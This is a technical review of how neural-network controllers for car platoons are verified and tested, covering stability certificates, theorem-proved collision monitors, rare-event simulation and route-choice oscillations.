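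Even the weights 0.6 and 0.45 guarantee that a line of any given length eventually settles down after the disturbance ends. The lead car's score falls by at least 40% per step, and the scores of the cars behind it fall in turn. The only missing guarantee is a single limit that holds for lines of every length.

A falling score does not mean that every car's speed varies less than that of the car ahead. Suppose the score always lies between one and four times the car's deviation from its steady state. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the second car's deviation could be three times the first car's, because 0.75·4 = 3. This growth can't accumulate, and ten cars behind the first, the deviation is at most 0.23 times the first car's. The theorem rules out unlimited growth along the line, but it does not guarantee a disturbance gain of at most 1 for each car. Zhou and colleagues measured the gain separately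 in simulation.

### Training, checking and retraining

Zhou and colleagues start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, then train it further together with the score functions and the weights. The training penalises departures from the original controller's decisions, scores outside their permitted bounds, and violations of the weighted-sum condition. The software rescales the weights so that they always add up to less than 1.

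A low penalty on the training examples does not guarantee that the conditions hold in other states, so a second program, the verifier, searches the whole permitted range for a state that violates one. Zhou and colleagues name Marabou, a neural network verifier, as one suitable tool.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli explain how such a search can work. Their networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The verifier divides the range of states into boxes and calculates the lowest and highest input that each unit can receive within a box. Suppose a unit's input is 2 · gap error − speed error + 1. In a box where the gap error lies between 0 and 1 and the speed error between −0.5 and 0.5, the input lies between 0.5 and 3.5. The unit therefore passes on its input unchanged everywhere in this box, and the verifier can treat it as a simple sum.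 If the input could have either sign, the verifier has to check both cases.

An optimisation program then looks for the largest rise in the score within the box. It replaces curved parts of the system's motion with straight-line bounds, so its answer may be too high but never too low. If the answer is below zero, the score falls from every state in the box, including untested ones.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues add it to the training data with 20 slightly altered copies, which help the networks learn the right behaviour for the whole area around it. Training and checking then repeat until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The line of cars needed two rounds, the drones three and the power grids six. The process is not guaranteed to succeed, and a failure would not show that the controller is unstable.

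### A margin for errors in the model

The verifier checks a learned model of how the cars move, which differs from the real cars. Zhou and colleagues compare the two on a grid of states and add an allowance for the space between grid points:

error bound = largest error on the grid + ½ · (L_real + L_model) · (1 + L_controller) · grid diagonal

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much an output can change for a given change in the input. The verified condition must hold with a margin of at least this error bound times the Lipschitz constant of the score.

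Suppose the grid covers four quantities in steps of 0.1, so each cell has a diagonal of 0.2. If every smoothness bound is 1 and the largest error on the grid is 0.02, the margin is 0.42, of which 0.40 comes from the space between grid points. Halving the steps would reduce the margin to 0.22 but require 16 times as many points.

The margin makes the condition impossible to meet at the steady state itself, a problem the theorem does not address. In steady driving without a disturbance, all scores are zero, so the condition would require a next score of at most −0.42, but scores can't be negative. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small area around the steady state from their check. They acknowledge that this can show that a system ends up close to its steady state, but not that it settles there exactly.

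A similar repair would work for a line of cars. If we drop the margin and treat the model error as another disturbance, an error of 0.42 raises the limit on the scores by 4.2 when the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, but the limit still does not depend on the number of cars.

### One check for many cars

The condition each car must meet involves only its own state and those of its neighbours. If 50 cars follow the same rule in the same arrangement, checking one car covers them all. Adding a car at the back requires checking only that car, provided the cars ahead do not react to it.

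Zhou and colleagues also allow for some differences between vehicles. If a parameter enters the equations of motion linearly and the score is convex, checking the parameter's extreme values also covers all the values in between.

The theorem on reuse doesn't cover lines of cars longer than the verified one, though the researchers apply it to them. It requires each car in the new line to be matched with a different car in the verified line. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, correct this by matching each car together with its neighbours, separately from the rest of the line, which is enough for the proof.

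For 10 cars, training and checking everything took 1,773 s, and reuse cut this to 1,108 s. For 50 cars, the full procedure exceeded the four-hour limit, while reuse again took about 1,108 s because the computer solved the same small problem in both cases. With reuse, longer lines therefore add no work, but these times do not show how large a network the verifier can handle.

The check took only about 47 s for the 50 cars, and training took the rest of the time. An authority with access to the networks could therefore check a manufacturer's certificate much faster than the manufacturer can produce one.

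### Disturbance gains in simulation

Zhou and colleagues tested the controllers with a speed disturbance that repeated every 15 seconds. The table shows the largest gain between neighbouring cars.

| Controller | Disturbance of 4 m/s | Disturbance of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| With the 2023 compositional certificate | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| With the string-stability certificate | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

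The original network hardly amplified the smaller disturbance but amplified the larger one more than fourfold from one car to the next. A linear approximation can't reproduce this difference, which supports Zhou and colleagues' objection to judging a network by its slopes near a steady state.

With the certificate, the gain stayed just below 1 at both sizes. If every car had a gain of 0.9932, a disturbance would shrink by half after passing through about 100 cars. This is a small safety margin, though the certificate does not depend on measuring the gain precisely.

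The table covers only one rhythm, and slower ones may be harder to damp, as they were for the full-size sedan that Gunter and colleagues tested. The certificate covers every rhythm within its region, but it limits scores rather than gains. Simulating a range of rhythms would fill this gap and take little computation.

### Keeping the cars inside the verified region

The verifier can only search a bounded range of gaps, speeds and disturbances. If a car leaves this range, the proof no longer applies to that car or the cars behind it. Zhou and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the cars stay within the range.

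Ledesma Martin and Pauli show how to prove that a single system stays inside a region. They look at the states just outside the region that the system could reach from inside in one step, and find the lowest score among them. A system that starts inside with a lower score can't leave, because its score would have to rise, and the score can't rise.

The same idea works for a line of cars. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, the disturbance term is at most 1, and the lowest score just outside the region is 15. If all cars start below 15, their next scores are at most 0.9·15 + 1 = 14.5, so they stay inside. If the lowest score outside is only 8, the next scores could reach 8.2 and a car might leave. The region must be large enough for the disturbances the guarantee is meant to cover.

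Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) include a step of this kind and also allow for delays in the messages between cars. They choose a target level for the scores, which would have to be at least 10 in the example. According to their theorem, if the cars start in a given set of states, their scores fall below this level within a calculable time and stay there.

A car that receives old messages may react late, so its score can rise for a while even though the controller works well. Above the target level, the condition therefore applies only if the highest recent score among the car and its neighbours is at most p times the car's present score, where p is slightly above 1. If p is 1.2 and the car's score is 10, a recent score above 12 in the car ahead exempts it.

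This exception weakens the proof. A car in steady motion has a score near zero, so it is exempt just when the car ahead brakes hard. The condition, as stated, then does not limit how far its score may jump. The exemption does not apply below the target level, so the argument is much stronger for disturbances small enough to keep all the cars below that level.

The theorem also assumes that each car measures its own state and carries out commands without delay, which was not true of the commercial cars that Makridis and colleagues tested. In simulation with message delays, the certified controller had a tracking error of 1.78 under the 7 m/s disturbance, compared with 2.23 for the original. This error is an average over all the cars, so it does not show whether the disturbance grew along the line.

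### Human drivers in the certified line

Every vehicle in the line, including those with human drivers, has to meet the weighted-sum condition. Training can change how the automated cars drive, but for a human driver it can only search for a suitable score function.

A certificate can still hold when some human drivers amplify disturbances. Suppose that automated cars have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and human drivers 0.6 and 0.45. We can sometimes bring all the sums below 1 by measuring the human drivers' scores on a smaller scale. This works for a repeating pattern of one automated car and two human drivers, because 0.75 · 1.125 · 1.125 is about 0.95. With three human drivers, the product is about 1.07, and no rescaling can bring all the sums below 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the order and share of automated cars, which change constantly on a motorway.

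The margin for model error is also harder to justify for human drivers. It requires a smoothness bound on the real behaviour, which Zhou and colleagues treat as known from physics. That is reasonable for the motion of a vehicle, but a driver may switch suddenly from the accelerator to the brake when the gap shrinks by a few centimetres, and no finite set of recordings can rule out an even sharper reaction between the recorded states.

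The simulated human drivers follow a formula similar to the one Zheng and colleagues used, so the learned model only had to approximate another model. Before anyone could use such a certificate on a road, researchers would have to train the model on data from real drivers and account for how much those drivers differ.

### Certificates for changing neighbours

A certificate for a fixed line of cars no longer applies when another car cuts in. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) allows neighbours to change. Each vehicle or robot considers a limited number of others within range, and any that are out of range have zero weight. A second set of functions covers collision avoidance.

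This certificate proves that the vehicles reach and keep their intended state when nothing disturbs them. It does not prove string stability, because its condition on the weights is too weak. For example, each car's score might change at a rate of at most −0.4 times its own score plus 0.45 times the score of the car ahead. These weights pass the test for a line of any length, but they allow a lasting disturbance to grow by 12.5% from each car to the next. Zhou, Wu and Yang leave disturbances and delays to future work.

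Training and checking the networks took 2,223 s for a line with three following cars and 7,207 s for six, and the full procedure did not finish for 30. The three-car certificate was then reused for 30 and 300 cars. In simulation, the average time to collision rose only from 27.4 to 27.9, while the speed tracking error rose by 12% compared with the original controller. The simulated cars always kept their order, so this experiment did not test what happens when a car cuts in.

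### How large a network can be checked

The controllers and certificates of Zhou and colleagues are three-layer networks with 64 units per hidden layer. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controller has 177 adjustable numbers. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and on a simple vehicle that steers along a circle, each with two state values. Training and checking usually took a few minutes, but with one type of score function, the verifier failed in one of five attempts to certify the pendulum within the 15-minute limit. They leave systems with more state values to future work.

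Delays add many inputs, because the check has to cover recent states as well as the present one. With two values per car, one neighbour and a delay of up to five steps, it has to cover 24 numbers. Even three grid values for each number would give about 280 billion points. Zhou, Wang and Yang therefore check only the histories that cars can reach from the chosen starting states. Together with reuse, this cut the time to about 380 s for 10 and 50 cars alike. Without either shortcut, the check did not finish within five hours even for 10 cars.

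Contraction metrics, certificates that can show that a system's possible paths draw closer together, face similar limits. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes formally verifying them as a significant challenge, because existing methods rely on sampling arguments or overly cautious bounds.

These methods are far from being able to verify a network that drives from camera images, because it has far more inputs and nobody can specify the full range of images it might receive. A developer could instead use a large network to estimate the gap and the speeds, and a small, verified one to set the acceleration. The proof would then have to treat estimation errors as disturbances, and someone would have to establish how large those errors can be.

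### Networks that are stable by construction

Developers can also restrict a network so that any version of it is stable, so they don't need to search for counterexamples. Brian Delgado, Anh-Tu Nguyen and Hamid Taghavifar do this in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (September 2026). A conventional controller provides most of the control, and a small neural network adds a correction. After training, the software replaces the network's parameters with the nearest ones that satisfy a matrix inequality. This inequality limits the network's gain, which here means the total size of its corrections over time relative to its inputs.

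Suppose the network's gain is at most 0.2, and the car turns corrections into new errors with a gain of at most 4. An error of 1 then leads to a correction of at most 0.2, which causes a new error of at most 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. Because 4 · 0.2 is less than 1, the errors die away whatever the network has learned.

The limit on the network's gain does not ensure that the network improves the driving. Without the network, a disturbance can cause errors of at most 4 times its size in this example. With it, the proven limit is

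4 · (1 + 0.2) / (1 − 4 · 0.2) = 24

The proof therefore limits the harm the network can do, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

String stability requires a second, usually stricter limit on the network's gain. The proof adds up the effects of disturbances in all the cars ahead. The bound on the effect from a car n places ahead is proportional to 1/n^1.5. The sum 1 + 1/2^1.5 + 1/3^1.5 + … never exceeds 2.62, so the total stays bounded however long the line is. The result covers only disturbances with finite total energy, which must eventually fade.

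Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on three small vehicles, one leader and two followers, with a nominal mass of 4 kg each. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| | Conventional controller | With learned correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error, first follower | 6.3 cm/s | 4.3 cm/s | 33% |
| Speed error, second follower | 5.6 cm/s | 4.0 cm/s | 30% |
| Gap error, first follower | 21.7 cm | 12.8 cm | 41% |
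| Gap error, second follower | 13.6 cm | 11.9 cm | 12% |

The learned correction reduced every error in physical vehicles, a kind of evidence that the work of Zhou and colleagues lacks. But it is weak evidence of string stability, because two followers are too few to show how a disturbance develops along a line. The second follower's gap error was 63% of the first's with the conventional controller and 93% with the learned correction, so the errors shrank less from one car to the next even though both were smaller. The paper also doesn't give the gain limit used in the experiment, so readers can't check whether the vehicles met the condition for string stability.

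The proof assumes that the vehicle carries out every command exactly. Delgado and colleagues state that they neglect limits on the strength and response speed of the motor and brakes. If the controller commands braking at 7 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 5, the car no longer behaves like the one in the proof. This mismatch is most likely during hard braking, when a growing disturbance is also most dangerous. Zhou and colleagues include limits on the commanded acceleration in the network they verify, but their simulated cars reach that acceleration instantly.

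## One neural driver tested by simulation and by proof

Proving that disturbances do not grow along a line of cars does not rule out collisions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) address collisions in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They trained a small neural network to drive on a motorway in highway-env, an open-source simulator, and then searched for every situation in which its decisions could lead to a crash. They examined the same driver by simulation and by proof, so we can compare the results.

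### A proof for trips of any length

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The researchers used it on a model of two cars in one straight lane. The car ahead may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as its limits allow. The car behind makes a new decision at least once every T seconds. Its braking power may vary, but it can always brake at b or harder, and neither car can brake harder than B.

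Like the safe speed of the Toyotas in Nashville, the braking condition compares stopping distances. If the car ahead brakes at B and the car behind at b, they do not collide as long as

gap > v² / (2·b) − v_ahead² / (2·B)

where v is the speed of the car behind. If that car wants to hold its speed or accelerate until its next decision, it needs more room, because it travels further and may be going faster when it starts to brake. For a chosen acceleration a, and a car that is still moving after T seconds, the condition adds

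extra gap = (1 + a/b) · (v·T + a·T²/2)

The table gives the required gaps when both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), b is 5 m/s², B is 8 m/s², and the car behind decides once a second.

| Action of the car behind | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² or harder | 23.4 m |
| Hold its speed | 48.4 m |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 65.8 m |

Each permitted action leaves the car able to stop in time if it brakes at its next decision, so braking is always a safe choice. The same argument applies to every later decision, so it covers a trip of any length, whereas a simulation covers only the period simulated. KeYmaera X checked this part of the proof in under a minute.

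The result extends to a line of cars of any length. The proof holds whatever the car ahead does within its limits, including reacting to another car, so if every car meets the condition, none hits the car in front. String stability is harder to derive from pairs of cars, so its certificates need an extra condition on how strongly neighbours affect each other.

The theorem does not cover lane changes, though cars often cut in on real motorways. If another car cuts in 15 m ahead at the same speed, the gap is below the 23.4 m needed for braking. The theorem excludes such starting points because no controller could guarantee safety from them.

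### How the proof becomes a runtime monitor

A method called ModelPlex turns the proven condition into a formula that software can check at each decision. The formula uses the positions and speeds of the two cars and the action the network has chosen, but not the network's weights, so the check also works for a black box.

Prebet and colleagues used the formula in a runtime monitor, which replaces any action that fails the check with braking. They also used it in a shield, which is similar to the action mask on Interstate 24. Of the network's three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate), the shield allows only those that pass the check. Finally, they had a verifier search all the states covered by the proof for one in which the network would choose a forbidden action. If the verifier found none, the network could drive without a monitor.

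A monitor enforces only what its formula expresses. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which builds a monitor for a faulty cruise control, describes a central challenge as writing a formal condition that accurately captures the desired behaviour. Freedom from collision is relatively easy to write as a formula because it means keeping a minimum distance between two cars.

### Thousands of crashes behind a clean record

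The first network drove flawlessly in the simulator it had trained in, but the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network made a forbidden choice. When the researchers started the simulator from states in these regions, they saw hundreds of crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

They then trained a second network on harder examples, in which a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because verification time grows exponentially with network size.

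| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the search | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with forbidden choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found with ordinary traffic ahead | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found with hard braking ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The search for the second network covered situations with up to five cars, while the first search covered only two, so the higher crash counts do not mean that the second network was worse.

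The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a car braking hard ahead, which by the usual statistics puts its crash rate in such runs below about 0.3%. This result and the verifier's can both be correct, because the random runs rarely started in the states the verifier found. The number of regions does not measure how often a car would enter them on a road, but someone relying on the 1,000 runs alone would not have known the regions existed.

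When the car ahead braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a monitor and in none of the runs with either the monitor or the shield.

### Where the specification and the simulator disagreed

The researchers traced many of the network's faults to differences between the written specification of the driving task and the simulator meant to represent it.

The networks supplied with the task raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed to match the target. The "brake" command only lowered the target, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to it by speeding up toward 15 m/s. The proof did not apply to these networks, so the researchers had to train their own.

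The simulator also gave the car full braking power at all times, although the specification allowed for weaker brakes. The simulated drivers, who followed the Intelligent Driver Model, hardly ever made an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the starting positions covered only a small part of the permitted range. Early braking was therefore rarely necessary in training, and tests in the same simulator could not reveal that the network hadn't learned to do it.

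The simulation also produced some false crashes. For the second network, 181 of the crashes with ordinary traffic and 40 of those with hard braking occurred even when the car made an emergency stop, although the theorem rules out a crash in that case. These crashes came from rounding, because the simulator moves cars forward in short time steps. They disappeared with finer steps, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained.

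Prebet and colleagues treat the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that in practice it can be the other way round.

### Why safe traffic may not flow

The collision condition does not require a minimum speed or limit how much a slowdown can grow from one car to the next. A road full of stationary cars satisfies it, and so does a car that brakes at every opportunity.

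A car can pass the check in steady traffic and still be string unstable. If all cars brake equally well and decide once a second, a car needs a gap of 25 m to hold a speed of 25 m/s. The car from the worked example with a time gap of 1 s and a standstill gap of 3 m keeps a gap of 28 m, so it passes, but it amplifies slow disturbances by up to 5.6%.

*Nonlinear Adaptive Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2020) points out that string stability does not guarantee that cars avoid collisions. FollowerStopper, the rule that calmed the Arizona ring, was designed for flow. Its safety distances depend on how fast the car is closing in on the one ahead, not on how fast it is travelling. At 25 m/s behind a car at the same speed, it would accept a gap of just over 6 m, far less than the 23.4 m in the table. At the 7.5 m/s driven on the ring, the braking limits behind that 23.4 m figure require only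 about 2 m plus the distance covered before the car reacts. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) notes that nobody had tested the rule physically above 8 m/s and proposes a version whose distances vary with speed.

In dense traffic, a monitor can even start a phantom jam. Suppose a car with the limits in the table drives at 25 m/s with a gap of 50 m, and the car ahead slows by 0.6 m/s. Holding speed now requires a gap of 50.3 m, so the monitor brakes at 5 m/s² until the next decision a second later. The car loses 5 m/s, more than eight times as much as the car ahead did, and the driver behind has to react.

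Such a strong reaction was unnecessary, because slowing at 0.5 m/s² would also have satisfied the condition. The network could not choose this because it had only three actions, and the monitor's fallback always brakes at b or harder. A monitor that applied the gentlest permitted correction would keep the same safety proof and disturb traffic much less.

In simulations by Prebet and colleagues, the monitored car accelerated or braked at every time step, and the shielded car held its speed in only 6.3% of time steps. Part of this may come from the network itself. A car that never holds its speed is likely to be unpleasant to follow, but the study did not measure what happened to cars further back.

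Engineers have looked for controllers that are both safe and smooth. Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024), in *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, explain that braking more gently when the car ahead slows makes traffic smoother but raises the risk of a collision. They use a safety filter that changes the controller's command only when that command would violate a safety condition, and then as little as possible. *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests a similar division, in which collision avoidance takes over inside a safety boundary and, outside it, the controller aims for smooth traffic.

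Researchers have proved safety and string stability together for hand-written rules. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) does this for a cruise control with a constant time gap, but notes that such rigorous proofs are still relatively rare. Most studies prove safety but examine stability only for small disturbances or in simulation. A monitored neural network currently has only the safety guarantee.

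### What 10,000 clean rush hours prove

Most developers would therefore test traffic flow by simulation. Suppose a company simulates 10,000 rush hours with its learned rule, each with different random traffic, and none ends in gridlock or a severe wave. If the probability of such a failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 rush hours in 10,000 fail.

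A region with 100 busy corridors and 250 weekdays has 25,000 corridor rush hours a year. At 3 failures in 10,000, about 7 would fail each year. To bring the limit down to one a year, the company would need 75,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 12 a year, and the company would have to start counting runs again after a software fix.

Crashes are rarer still. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step, and shows that estimates stay noisy even with extremely large datasets. Estimating the probability to within about 10% requires roughly 100 observed crashes, which would take 100 million time steps at the higher rate and 100 billion at the lower.

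These calculations assume that the runs are independent and really differ from one another. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios, only 4 of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Simulation is still a cheap and effective way to find faults that would be slow and dangerous to find on public roads. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The tests took 936 hours of computing and revealed unsafe situations that nobody had scripted. In these tests, the software crashed about once every 240 miles (390 km), roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

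For better drivers, whose failures are much rarer, testers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and corrects the estimate to match. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one run in 10,000 and leads to a crash one time in ten. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 50 crashes. If the testers make the cut-in happen in every second run, about 1,000 runs are enough. Each crash then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, because the cut-in was 5,000 times more frequent than in normal traffic. The estimated crash rate is 50 / 5,000 / 1,000, or one crash in 100,000 runs, which matches the true rate.

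*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* uses a version of this method that selects the most critical vehicle near the tested car and makes that vehicle's manoeuvres more dangerous, while all the others drive normally. This approach suits crashes between two cars, but it is harder to apply to a growing wave, in which dozens of drivers each brake slightly too hard and none does anything dangerous.

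Subset simulation, which divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps, seems better suited to traffic. Testers could first estimate how often traffic on the slowest stretch of road falls below 40 km/h. Starting from the runs in which it did, they could estimate how often it falls below 20 km/h, then repeat the process for 10 km/h and for a standstill. If each step has a probability of one in ten, a standstill occurs in one run in 10,000. At 1,000 runs per step, this takes about 4,000 runs, while ordinary simulation would need hundreds of thousands for similar accuracy.

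In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test driving systems say they already use techniques of this kind, but that scenarios with many variables limit them. A single run of a rush hour with 2,000 cars, each with its own starting time, desired speed and preferred gap, depends on at least 6,000 numbers.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Rare-event sampling gives a better estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but the failure rate on the road may be different. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the simulated ones, the corrected estimate in the example is too low by a factor of three. If real drivers do something that the simulated ones never do, the simulation gives that behavior a frequency of zero, and no correction can account for it. The same applies to conditions nobody thought to simulate, such as a convoy of farm vehicles on a commuter route.

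Models of human drivers are a particular problem for studying stability because most car-following models cannot reproduce the string stability measured in human driving, according to the *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning*. Even a small error can reverse the result. If simulated drivers have a disturbance gain of 0.995 per car and real ones 1.005, a disturbance shrinks by about 40% over 100 simulated cars but grows by about 65% over 100 real ones. The Nashville team replayed recorded drives, which makes the lead car realistic but not the drivers behind it.

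Making other cars behave as extremely as possible does not solve this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that tests give highly inaccurate results when other vehicles create situations that the tested car cannot handle. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also finds that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how vehicles behave and in how often each kind of situation occurs. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

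In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained wave-damping cars in one range of simulated conditions, then tested them with weaker brakes, less grip and other changes. A measure of rear-end collision risk was supposed to stay below 20. For a car trained only under standard conditions, it rose from 19.3 to 31.0, and cars trained by three of the five methods exceeded the limit after the change. The first car still damped waves almost as well as before, with speed fluctuations about half those of the car ahead, so someone monitoring only traffic flow would have missed the increase in risk.

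Many simulations are also too small to show slow growth. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) searched for rare failures of a learned driver in highway-env, using two cars and runs of 25 seconds. This set-up is reasonable for finding collisions, but a wave with a period of one minute would not complete half a cycle in that time.

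Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, give an idea of how long a line of cars is needed to reveal instability. They fitted a standard car-following formula to recordings of human-driven and automated cars and calculated how disturbances pass along lines of 100. At 10 m/s, hardly any car amplified a disturbance by more than 7%, yet in the least stable mixes of vehicles, the worst 5% of lines amplified disturbances about 3.5-fold or more. A 3.5-fold increase spread evenly over 100 cars is about 1.3% per car, which would hardly show in a short line.

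The growing disturbances were slow, typically with periods of about a minute or more at 10 m/s and more than nine minutes at 20 m/s. Growth was strongest when many automated cars drove directly behind one another, so a simulation that spreads them evenly through the traffic may miss it. Lyu and colleagues checked their fits mainly on predictions two seconds ahead, so the exact figures for such slow waves are uncertain. They recommend including slow, regular speed changes in stability tests, and warn that short experiments may not detect the growing disturbances.

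### Road rules that emerged in simulation

Traffic can also look orderly in simulation for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars that all used the same network. The cars received a reward for reaching their destination and penalties for collisions, slow progress and jerky driving. Nobody programmed any traffic rules, but the cars learned to stop at traffic lights, keep to lanes, give way to cars that had reached a junction first, signal their direction, separate into fast and slow lanes, keep their distance and slow down for pedestrians.

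Several of these conventions depended on the simulator's settings. A car alone on the road had no reason to obey the lights, and violations became rarer as the researchers added cars. Traffic circled through the junction as if it were a roundabout when there were few cars, and formed lanes when there were more. When the researchers randomly deleted 25% or 50% of the distance readings, the cars kept to their lanes more consistently than with perfect sensors, but at 75% the training no longer worked well. Cars with better sensors had less need for the lights, because they could sometimes cross safely on red. A developer who fits better sensors and retrains the network might therefore lose a convention that other road users rely on.

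The rules were also less reliable than they sound. Cars respected the right of way about 85% of the time. They kept a safe distance in 98.45% of cases, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recorded traffic. This standard is lenient because it assumes that the car ahead keeps its speed, so two cars travelling equally fast can be almost touching and still meet it. The braking condition of Prebet and colleagues would require 23.4 m between them at 25 m/s.

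The simulated traffic lights had three numerical values instead of colours, so Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained network drive to find out which value it treated as red. On the simulated motorway, the faster cars settled in the right-hand lane, although drivers in most countries overtake on the left. Such conventions are arbitrary and work as long as every car follows the same ones. Two companies that train their fleets separately could each see orderly traffic in simulation, yet put cars with opposite conventions on the same road.

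## Fleets that learn which route to take

Even if every car follows the one ahead perfectly, traffic can swing between routes when too many drivers switch at once. The swings take minutes or days, so a test of how one car follows another can't reveal them.

### An equilibrium that is bad for everyone

Traffic researchers usually describe route choice by its user equilibrium, in which no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that people leave the slower route for the faster one until both take equally long. In equilibrium, all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route is faster.

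Suppose 1,000 cars can reach a town by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a bridge, which takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and a stretch of ring road, which always takes 10 minutes. The bridge comes before the ring road on the northern route and after it on the southern route. With 500 cars on each route, every trip takes 5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

The town then opens a short link that lets drivers cross both bridges and skip the ring road. The first drivers to use it need about 10 minutes, so others follow. Once all 1,000 cars take the link, each bridge takes 10 minutes and the whole trip takes 20. No driver gains by going back to the ring road, because it also takes 10 minutes, as long as the bridge it would replace. A coordinated plan that kept cars off the link would save everyone 5 minutes, but any single driver could then get there faster by taking the link.

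The ratio between the equilibrium and the best plan, here 20/15, is called the price of anarchy. Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, cites a proof that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 if travel times rise linearly with traffic. This example reaches that limit. The bound applies only to traffic that has reached an equilibrium.

### When switching settles and when it swings

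The two parallel roads in the earlier example each take 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on them. Splitting the 1,000 cars evenly gives 15-minute trips and is both the equilibrium and the best plan. If the split is 600 to 400, the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. Suppose the number of cars that switch roads each round is now proportional to the difference in trip times, rather than half the cars on the slower road. The table shows the number of cars on the first road.

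| Round | 40 cars switch per minute of difference | 110 cars switch per minute of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 520 | 380 |
| 2 | 504 | 644 |
| 3 | 501 | 327 |
| 4 | 500 | 707 |

Each car that switches makes one road 0.01 minutes faster and the other 0.01 minutes slower, which closes the difference by 0.02 minutes. If 40 cars switch for every minute of difference, they close 0.8 minutes of it, and the split settles. The limit is 100 cars, at which each road alternates forever between 600 and 400 cars. With 110, the correction is 2.2 minutes, so the difference reverses and becomes 1.2 times as large. By the ninth round all the cars are on the same road, and they then keep switching together. Every trip takes 20 minutes, although it would take 15 at equilibrium.

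*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a widely used learning rule. Each driver keeps a weight for each road, cuts it by a fixed percentage for every minute the road took, and chooses between the roads in proportion to their weights. For any percentage, there is a number of cars above which the traffic no longer settles. A smaller percentage, which means slower learning, raises this limit. For the two roads in the example and a cut of 10% per minute, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 3,800 cars.

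If the equilibrium split is uneven, enough traffic leads to chaos, in which tiny initial differences eventually produce completely different patterns. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends this to a wider family of learning rules. Chotibut and colleagues also prove that the average split over time still equals the equilibrium split. A road authority that looked only at monthly averages could therefore see the equilibrium split while traffic swung from one road to the other every day.

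Such proofs may not describe real commuters. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, study the related choice of when to leave home. They prove that a broad class of day-to-day adjustments is unstable in their model, but note that nobody observes this instability in reality. Habit may partly explain the difference, and software would lack it unless developers built it in.

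### Why software makes more cars switch at once

Of 1,000 drivers who mostly keep to their usual road, 40 might switch for each minute of difference in travel time. If a navigation app leads three times as many to switch, the rate rises to 120 cars per minute of difference and the swings in traffic grow.

Identical software can make a whole fleet switch roads together. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cars belong to a fleet whose program always picks the road that was faster the day before, while the other 700 drivers stay evenly split. The fleet's road then carries 650 cars and takes 16.5 minutes, while the other takes 13.5. The next day the whole fleet switches to the other road, making that one slower. The fleet's passengers lose 1.5 minutes every day compared with an even split.

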